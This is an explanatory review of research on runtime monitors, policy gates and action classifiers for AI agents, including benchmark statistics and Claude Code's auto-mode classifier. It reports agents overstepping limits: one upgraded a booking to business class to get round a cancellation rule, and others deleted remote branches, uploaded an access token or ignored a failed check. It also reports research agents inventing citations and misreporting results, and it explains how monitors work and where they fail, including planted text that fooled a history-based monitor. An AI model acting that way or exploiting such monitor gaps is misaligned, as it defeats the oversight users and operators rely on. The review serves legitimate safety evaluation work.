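The three-state automaton could find this violation too, but the solver is more useful when a rule connects values in different events. In one recorded run, an agent processing dashcam video had to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it, but the agent validated its final output and not the estimate. A monitor that only checked for some validation step could have accepted the run, whereas VIGIL can check that the agent validated the same item it used.

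Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 did not. They compared it with AgentSpec, with Progent, which gives agents a list of permitted tool calls, and with a language model that read each whole trace and judged it. The false positive rates below were calculated from their counts.

| Monitor | Violations flagged, out of 72 | Compliant runs flagged, out of 80 | Recall | FPR | Precision |
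|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 95.8% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 | 66.7% | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 55.6% | 58.8% | 46.0% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 47.2% | 15.0% | 73.9% |

VIGIL's false positive rate was exactly 10% (8 out of 80), not below 10% as the paper's abstract states. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 19%. Nearly half the runs in this test contained a violation. If only one in 100 did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9%.

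Li and colleagues also chose the runs themselves, looking for skills with enforceable rules. Many of the violations in these runs depend on earlier events, which favours a monitor that checks the whole trace. On two public benchmarks where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's lead almost disappeared. On AgentDojo, VIGIL's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.2%, compared with 94.1% for the language model and 91.9% for AgentSpec.

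VIGIL's errors came mainly from the first two steps. It missed a violation when an agent ran a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both actions happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the trace. In another case, the translating model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL wrongly flagged a change to a single appointment. When Li and colleagues stopped recording command arguments, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

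They also replayed 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, replacing outside commands with harmless stand-ins. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which they confirmed 34. In one case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or out of date. The version check failed, but the agent carried on with the deployment.

### FORGE and the origin of data

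The customer data rule flags every email sent after a read, whether or not the data influenced it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that tracks where the information behind each action came from. It builds a graph with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. The graph also helps when several agents work at once, since an earlier event in one agent's run may have no effect on another agent.

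Users write policies for FORGE in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. One policy blocks an action if three facts hold:

- The action sends something to an outside recipient.
- Untrusted input has influenced it.
- Sensitive data has influenced it.

Influence passes along the graph's arrows, so if a tool result depends on an untrusted document and an email depends on the tool result, FORGE treats the email as influenced by the document too. Another policy blocks a protected action if the graph contains no approval for it.

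FORGE guarantees that no action forbidden by the policy takes place, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph contains all the relevant influences. To meet the second condition, FORGE treats every message from a language model as depending on everything in the conversation so far, which can add arrows where there was no influence. As a result, after an agent has read an untrusted document and a secret file in the same conversation, the policy blocks all its later outside emails, including harmless ones.

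Palumbo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this caution by running live agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Some tasks include prompt injections, text placed in emails or documents to redirect the agent. The baseline was a prompt that repeats the user's request.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
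|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Prompt and FORGE's policy on data origin | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE prevented nearly all the attacks, but agents completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than without it. A stricter policy on information flow reduced ordinary task completion to 33.2%. Blocking can also help agents complete tasks. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE enforced the airline's rules on cancellations and bookings and gave agents the reason for each block. Their success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, presumably because some corrected their mistakes after a block.

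### Policies that return a probability

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes that a policy should calculate the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, its proposed next action, and information shared between all of an organisation's agents. The shared information matters for rules such as the separation between a bank's advisers and its traders, which two agents can break together even if each follows its own instructions.

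If policy j returns the probability π_j, the total score for the next action is

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π_n)

Suppose an agent has read data with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 and then tries to send an email outside the company. One of the paper's sample policies divides 3 by 5 and returns 0.6. If another policy returns 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.68. The organisation decides at which scores to allow the action, ask a person or end the task.

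The formula is correct only if the policies' violations are independent. If two policies respond to the same risk and each returns 0.5, the total is 0.75, although the real probability may still be 0.5. Many small scores can also produce a high total, as when fifty policies that each return 0.02 give 0.64. A sensitivity of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that 60% of such emails break a rule, so the score can't be used directly in Elkan's cost rule from the first section. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem, and they expect most policies in practice to be yes-or-no rules. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and some of them work for the company Kyvvu.

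### Testing formal rules on recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) asked what temporal logic adds to simple rules about single actions. They replayed published records instead of running agents. The records were mainly AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which seemingly harmless tool calls together cause harm when made in sequence.

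They wrote five general rules, one for each kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending information out, and changing settings or operating devices. Each rule requires an earlier approval. For deletions, the formula is

□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

Here ∀a means "for every a" and ◆ means "at some earlier time". A program sorted the tool calls into the five kinds by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names.

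| Runs | Number | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 123 | 36 | 29.3% |
| STAC attacks, final harmful step | 483 | 347 | 71.8% |

On AgentDojo, the temporal part of the rules had no effect on these results. The logs contain no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" was never true, and the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have given the same verdicts.

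The approvals were missing from the runs themselves, so better software could not have found them. In an AgentDojo run, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody has an opportunity to approve its actions. STAC has several user messages per run, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three of its 483 attacks. The customer data rule would have the same problem on AgentDojo, where a monitor would flag every outside email sent after a read.

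By contrast, in 52.5% of the 1,980 runs in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. Approval rules could therefore distinguish between runs there. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the rules flagged something before the final harmful action, and in another 17.7% they flagged only that action. Some of the early flags were probably for legitimate parts of the user's task, since the same rules often flag runs without any attack.

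### Where the 29.3% comes from

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checks before a database write, mentions without context that formal monitors flag 29.3% of benign runs. The number and description match the result by Kekatos and colleagues, which came from 36 flags in 123 runs by one model (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

The monitor's false-alarm rate varies greatly with the task. It flagged 19 of 24 benign banking runs (79%), because moving money is a normal part of banking, and 17 of 99 benign runs (17%) in the other three areas. Across 22 models, the overall rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%.

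The program's results also depend on how it sorts the tools. At first, the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched tools with "slack" in their names. The program counted 595 calls to these tools as approvals, and each approval switched off the rules for the rest of the run. After correcting this and a similar error, Kekatos and colleagues compared the program's sorting with labels they had assigned to 54 tools by hand. Using the hand-assigned labels raised detection to 79.9% and the share of benign runs flagged to 43.9%.

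Li and colleagues also used published AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, and their figures imply that VIGIL flagged about 11% of the compliant ones. They used different policies and selected the runs differently, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The difference still suggests that the 29.3% rate is due to the five broad rules and a log without approvals, and is weak evidence about formal monitoring in general.

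### When the log contains the relevant history

Kekatos and colleagues then tried two rules that use information from earlier in the run. One flags a bank transfer only if the recipient has not appeared in the account data before. The other flags an email only if the recipient is not already among the user's contacts.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
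| Transfer to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Any email or other export | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The transfer rule removed nearly half of the false alarms and lost about an eighth of the detections. This is an improvement, but not enough for automatic blocking, because precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2.9% if one banking run in 100 contained a successful attack.

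Kekatos and colleagues report that the reduction in false alarms is highly statistically significant when they combine the runs of all models. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the new rules only add a condition to the old ones and so could never have flagged more benign runs. The combined data also repeat the same tasks across models, which makes them less informative than the same number of separate tasks.

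Using the history also creates a weakness, because an attacker may be able to influence the log. In a test, planted text made the monitor treat unknown recipients as known in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged email runs. The researchers fixed this by accepting a recipient as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted text then had no effect, and the rules caught as many attacks as before without flagging more benign runs. On logs without planted text, the original and fixed versions gave the same results, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. The fix does not protect against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

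Some violations do not show in the order of actions. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or private information in a reply, which only a person or a model that reads the text can judge.

Rules with time limits remain untested on real agents. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that consent for sending data expires after 24 hours, and their monitor correctly allowed a send 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. But they wrote the logs for this test themselves, because none of the three attack collections records the time of each action. They propose that future benchmarks record 12 items for each event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data and an identifier for any approval. A benchmark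 also needs a user who can answer the agent, because otherwise there will be no approvals to record.

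## Rule checks before an AI agent changes a database

Software can check many business rules without a record of what the AI agent did earlier. For example, to decide whether a booking is too old to cancel, it only has to read the booking when the agent tries to cancel it. A gate is a small piece of code that runs such a check before a tool carries out the agent's request. If the request breaks the rule, the gate refuses it with a hard block, which the agent can't override.

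τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, tests customer-service agents in an airline and an online shop, among other settings. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records through tools. The agent's instructions include the company's written policy, but the airline's tools don't enforce most of it. The cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids this. No error message appears, so the agent may believe that it has done the job correctly. At the end of each run, the benchmark compares the database with a reference solution.

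### A forbidden cancellation

A simplified version of the airline's cancellation rule looks like this:

allow cancel(r) only if not flown(r) and (age(r) ≤ 24 hours or cabin(r) = business or insured(r))

Here r is the booking number that the agent passes to the tool, and the gate looks up everything else in the database. Insurance covers only some reasons for cancelling. The customer gives the reason in the conversation, so the agent still has to judge whether the insurance covers it.

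SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration by a vendor of policy software, describes task 48 of the benchmark, in which a customer claims to have booked that morning. The database shows that the booking is 13 days old. Suppose it is also an uninsured economy ticket for a future flight.

1. The agent believes the customer and calls the cancellation tool.
2. The gate looks up the booking. It is more than 24 hours old, not in business class and not insured, so the rule returns "reject".
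3. The tool never runs, and the booking stays as it was. Instead of the tool's usual result, the agent receives the reason for the refusal.
4. The agent tries again. Ideally, it now tells the customer that the airline can't cancel the booking. It might also repeat the same call and get the same refusal, or look for a way round the rule.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a run without gates in which an agent got round the rule by upgrading a booking to business class and then cancelling it. The gate above would have allowed the cancellation, because the booking was in business class by then. Catching this requires a rule about the whole sequence of actions, like those in the previous section. *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a violation, but the benchmark gave the run full marks. The benchmark compares the final databases, so its reference solution probably contains the same upgrade. Even the people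 who write and test these rules may therefore disagree about what this one forbids.

### Four gates on 50 airline tasks

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four gates on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Their main agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In 78% of the agent's failures without gates, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. They ran each task five times with the gates and five times without, and later repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task. They also tried the gates on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model.

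| Agent | Runs with gates, and again without | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

Tripling the number of runs did not narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. The extra runs show that the gain on these tasks was not luck, but they give little information about other tasks. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

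The gates also made the agent more consistent. GPT-4o mini succeeded in all five runs on 26% of tasks with the gates and 8% without them.

If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly on tasks where they blocked calls. In the first experiment, they blocked 132 calls in 83 of the 250 runs. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks with at least one block, and from 46.7% to 51.7% on the other 24, a rise that could be chance. For GPT-5.2, the gates blocked calls on 18 tasks, where success rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. On the remaining 32, it fell from 76.9% to 74.4%.

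### Which gates helped and which did harm

Reddy and colleagues counted a blocked call as correctly blocked if the reference solution also avoided the change the call would have made. They included a fifth gate that was not in the main test.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
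| Baggage must match the customer's allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy rules (not in the main test) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. A gate applies its rule mechanically, so if the programmer misread the policy, the gate repeats that mistake every time.

When the researchers removed the five gates one at a time, success fell only without the cancellation gate, by 2 points. They conclude that this gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but the test is weak evidence for that. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, although it had blocked only nine calls, all correctly, so differences of this size are probably noise. Task 48 is better evidence, because the agents refused the lying customer in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

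An agent can still fail a task after a gate correctly blocks a call. On task 39, the agent repeatedly received the same refusal and failed all five runs. With GPT-5.2, the gates made results worse on three tasks where they blocked calls.

The gates did not help in the benchmark's online shop, where many tools already reject forbidden changes and return an error. On eight shop tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of this small drop to a bug that made a gate block corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

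### A study that found no effect

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested different gates on the same 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of shop runs. The full set of gates made no statistically significant difference to this rate or to the share of correct decisions about whether to make a change, after correcting for eight tests.

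| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| Airline runs per model, with gates and again without | 250, then 750 | 150 |
| Agents | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
| Checker | fixed rules in code | GPT-4.1 mini with the written policy |
| Information checked | the database | an extract from the conversation |
| Measure of success | correct final database | a change made exactly when the task required one |
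| Result | 10 to 12 points better | no significant difference |

The number of runs explains little of the contrast, since running the same tasks more times barely narrowed the interval for Reddy and colleagues. Im's correction for eight tests made significance harder to reach, but the airline estimates for this measure of success were also close to zero or slightly negative. With GPT-4.1 mini, forbidden airline changes fell from 31 to 24 in 150 runs, which was the closest result to a benefit.

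The most likely explanation is that the checker received too little of the conversation. The checker was a language model, and Im's gates sent it the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, or only the last eight if the extract was still too long. In one shop run, the agent tried to modify a pending order, which the policy allows. The word "pending" came at character 950 of the tool's answer, so it was cut off. The checker rejected the change five times, and the run ended without the order being modified. In another run, the extract left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity.

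These cuts were more common in the shop, where 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, than in the airline tasks, where 28% were. Im traced the fault in two runs but did not measure how much it contributed overall, so it is a plausible but unproven cause.

Another part of the study suggests the checker would have performed poorly even with the full conversation. Two people labelled 120 runs and found 11 with forbidden changes. GPT-4.1 mini, the same model as in the gates, reviewed the complete records and approved 10 of the 11, and all 11 when given the written policy too. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, approved six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs in which the agent had done everything right (a false positive rate of 73%).

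The two results are compatible because Reddy and colleagues tested exact rules that read the database, while Im tested a small language model that read an incomplete conversation. A direct comparison would require testing both types of gate on the same agents.

### Evidence from other airline tests

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) also tests a rule-based gate on the airline tasks. The gate raised success from 39% to 54% for an agent with 235 billion parameters but made no difference for one with 35 billion, which rarely broke the policy. A gate can only help an agent that attempts forbidden changes, and larger models do not necessarily attempt fewer.

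Unlike Reddy and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a firmer instruction would work as well as a gate. They ran simulated office projects in which an agent had to complete steps in the right order and never repeat one without permission. The larger model handled 38% of projects correctly from the conversation alone, 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with an explicit instruction at each turn, and 98% when a gate also refused wrong steps. When the model reasoned before each reply, the difference between instructions and the gate was no longer significant.

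Writing the rules by hand takes time and, as the baggage gate shows, can lead to mistakes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate the written policy into rules, which ordinary code then applied. They tested the system themselves, with a small open model as the agent.

| | Changes that broke the policy | Changes that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, without gates | 234 | 119 |
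| Airline, with gates | 3 | 113 |
| Shop, without gates | 188 | 423 |
| Shop, with gates | 40 | 542 |

The share of airline changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, while the number of compliant changes stayed almost the same. In the shop, where Reddy and colleagues had found few violations for gates to block, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The findings probably differ in part because Yu and colleagues also counted changes that the customer had not confirmed, and a tool can't detect a missing confirmation from the state of the order.

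The translated rules were not safe to use without changes. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that the agent needed for authentication. Automatic checks found structural faults in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. Other rules seemed reasonable but blocked ordinary work. To find them, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded runs without gates and counted how often each rule would have refused a call in a successful run. During development, they found a rule that would have refused 96% of such calls.

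### When the data has changed

A gate can also fail because the facts change between the agent's decision and the write. Suppose version 17 of a record shows that a snapshot (a saved copy of some data) has passed validation, so an agent decides to publish the snapshot. Before the agent acts, another program updates the record to version 18. Publishing is still safe if the program only added an audit entry, but it is a mistake if the snapshot has since failed validation.

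A guard that compares version numbers blocks the agent in both cases. It correctly detects that the data is out of date, but outdated data is a poor indicator of whether the action is unsafe. Zheng and colleagues measured the difference on PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, with 16 operations such as restarting a job or granting someone access. They compared three guards while another program changed the data just before each write.

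| The guard blocks the write if | Blocked after a harmless change | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the database has changed | 100% | 0 |
| the record's version number has changed | 80% | 0 |
| the conditions for a safe write no longer hold | 0% | 0 |

The percentages come from 1,600 harmless changes per guard. The version guard blocked every write after a harmless change to the record itself. Its rate is 80% because the other one-fifth of the harmless changes affected a separate note. The test contained an equal number of dangerous changes, so the version guard's precision was 56%. It would be lower in any system where most changes are harmless.

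In a second test, 16 programs kept changing records while the agents worked. The version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of those changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, agents safely completed 33.5% of attempts with the version guard and 77.8% with the guard that checked conditions.

The narrower guard depends on a complete list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions did not cover, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it, and the guard missed all five. The version guard caught three, because those changes altered the record. Blocking on any change to the record is crude, but gives some protection against dangers nobody thought of. The other two, a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete and a used-up quota, were stored elsewhere, and no guard caught them.

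Adding a missing condition may not be enough. Even with a check for new references, the database still deleted the file if another program was adding a reference at the same moment. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, so that one waited for the other.

### Whether agents repair what a monitor flags

Zheng and colleagues also tested what agents do after a justified block, when repeating the write would be unsafe. They used four small open models and varied the message the agent received.

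| Information after the block | Agents that tried the unsafe write again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A condition has failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition has failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The guard would have stopped these attempts too, but each one wastes time and can end in a loop like the one on task 39. The explanation a gate returns may therefore account for part of the improvement Reddy and colleagues found, as they acknowledge.

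Repairing finished work is harder than giving up a forbidden write. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested such repairs in *RIDAR*, using agents that run experiments and write research reports. Violations included inventing citations, tuning a method on the test data and describing results incorrectly. Simple predicates can't detect most of these, so a language model monitored each run and sent the agent feedback when it found a problem. When the agent tried to finish, the system kept the session open until the monitor had reviewed the remaining steps, and gave the agent a limited number of chances to correct its work.

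The researchers compared 60 runs that had this feedback with 60 earlier runs of the same tasks by the same agents. The runs with feedback ended with an average of 9.4 violations, down 36.8% from 14.9. The total fell by 328, and 198 of that drop came from fewer invented citations, misused sources and misreported results. An agent can often fix these problems by editing the report, whereas fixing a method tuned on the test data may require new experiments.

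In eight of the 60 pairs, the run with feedback ended with more violations than the one without. Siow and colleagues examined all 67 violations left in those eight runs:

- The monitor had missed 85.1% of them (57).
- It had detected 10.4% (7), but the time limit ran out before the feedback reached the agent.
- The agent had received feedback about 4.5% (3) but repaired them only partly, for instance by correcting one of several occurrences.

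These figures suggest that detection was a bigger problem than the agents' willingness to make corrections. However, the 67 violations are only about 12% of those left in all 60 runs, and they come from the runs where the feedback seemed to work worst. Missed violations may make up a smaller share in the other runs. The repair rate also can't be calculated from this breakdown, because it leaves out the violations agents repaired. That would require a count of all the feedback agents received and of the violations they then fixed.

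The 36.8% reduction is uncertain too. Siow and colleagues counted the remaining violations with a more thorough version of the same monitor. Both versions use the same language model and list of questions to propose violations, but the more thorough one also uses a different model to check each proposal and search for violations that the first model missed. In a separate test against human experts, this version found 83% of the violations that the experts had marked, and 87% of its findings were correct. The second model makes it less likely that both versions miss the same violation, but if they do, the agent gets no feedback about it and it doesn't appear in the final count.

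## The classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code

A programmer can write an airline's cancellation rule in one line of code, but not the rule that a coding agent must not go beyond what its user authorised. Users set the limits in ordinary language, differently in every conversation, and leave most of them unsaid. For example, deleting a folder may be what one user wants but cause serious harm for another.

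Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses Claude models to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. At first, the user had to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an alternative called auto mode, in which a language model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

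The classifier is mainly meant to stop what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but does something the user would not have approved. In one incident from the company's log, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

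### From a request to a refusal

Suppose a developer types "clean up my old branches". Claude lists the branches, picks those that look old and proposes a command that would delete them from the team's server. The command then goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies its fixed rules. Tools that only read need no approval, and neither do edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review those through version control. Users can also name commands that Claude Code must always allow, always refuse or always ask about. It ignores "allow" rules that are broad enough to let any program run. No fixed rule covers the deletion, so the command goes to the classifier.
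2. In the fast stage, the classifier answers only yes or no to the question of whether to block. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately.
3. If the answer is yes, the same model examines the same input again, this time reasoning before it decides. It compares the command with more than 20 block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. The deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the classifier blocks it.
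4. Claude receives the refusal and the reason in place of the command's output, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the developer.

Anthropic's documentation describes two kinds of block rule. A user can override a soft rule with a message that specifically describes the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises Claude to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. No message can override a hard rule, such as the one against sending data to untrusted destinations. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

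The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents Claude from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page. But it also means the classifier often lacks facts that Claude has. If a command would cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the job in a list or made it up.

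After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the user for approval. If Claude Code is running unattended, it ends the process instead.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

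| | FPR on real calls | FNR on real overeager actions | FNR on synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can remove flags but never add any. It removed about 95% of the false flags. It also removed about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions, and this raised the FNR from 6.6% to 17%:

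0.066 + (1 − 0.066) × 0.11 ≈ 0.17

Without the second stage, auto mode would hardly work for long tasks. The false positive rate would be 8.5%, so a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after an average of about 235 harmless calls. With the second stage, the rate is 0.4% and the average rises to 5,000 calls.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

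The 17% is uncertain because it represents only nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs.) The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the fast stage and choose what the classifier reads. Both choices probably make the published rate somewhat too low.

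### How many blocks are correct

Anthropic does not report how often Claude attempts something unauthorised. If it does so in one action in 1,000, the formula from the first section gives a precision of 17%. Per 100,000 actions, 83 of the 483 blocks would be correct. (The FNR is also 17%, by coincidence.) The fast stage alone would have a precision of 1.1%.

A false-negative rate between 9% and 30% gives a precision between 15% and 19%, but precision falls to 2% if one action in 10,000 is a violation.

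Low precision is tolerable because a false block usually only makes Claude try again. With a precision of 17%, blocking is worthwhile if an unauthorised action does more than about five times as much harm as a needless retry. It is less clear whether the second stage is worthwhile. Per 100,000 actions, it prevents about 8,100 false blocks but lets through about ten more violations, so it is worthwhile only if a violation does less harm than roughly 780 retries. Deleting a production database does much more harm than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

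### Developers who approve everything

Auto mode's error rates mean little without a comparison to the person it replaces. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It attributes this partly to approval fatigue, where people who see many prompts stop reading them. By August, users were accepting 97%.

Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because even a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were unauthorised. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about 48% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let Claude run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

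In a direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The other cells of this table are derived from Anthropic's published figures.

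| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person had also reviewed every command, the person and the classifier together would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Most testers clicked through the prompts, as the Citigroup trader did with a list of warnings, and they became less careful with practice. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

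The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistaken approval did them no harm. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully and recognise its name. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more cautious than usual. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to be weak at judging whether the user has consented. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands either side rejected, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

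Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. The study supports the claim that auto mode is safer than an average user clicking through prompts, but it does not show that auto mode is safer than a user who reads each command. Anthropic wrote in March that the change was "arguably a regression" for such a user.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from users who had agreed to the use of their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 meant serious damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in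 auto mode.

These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm if the safety systems flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Users also chose the mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many developers do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better.

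Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included a block, which she takes as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow people down. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block. One would therefore expect a similar figure even if Claude never attempted anything unauthorised.

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks the classifier missed. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old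 one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the shared ones, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The test used hidden attacks, so Anthropic probably did not just fix the examples it was given. However, it did not publish a new false positive rate, so part of the improvement may come from stricter blocking. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published all the results in this comparison between auto mode and manual approval, including Apollo's.

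Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

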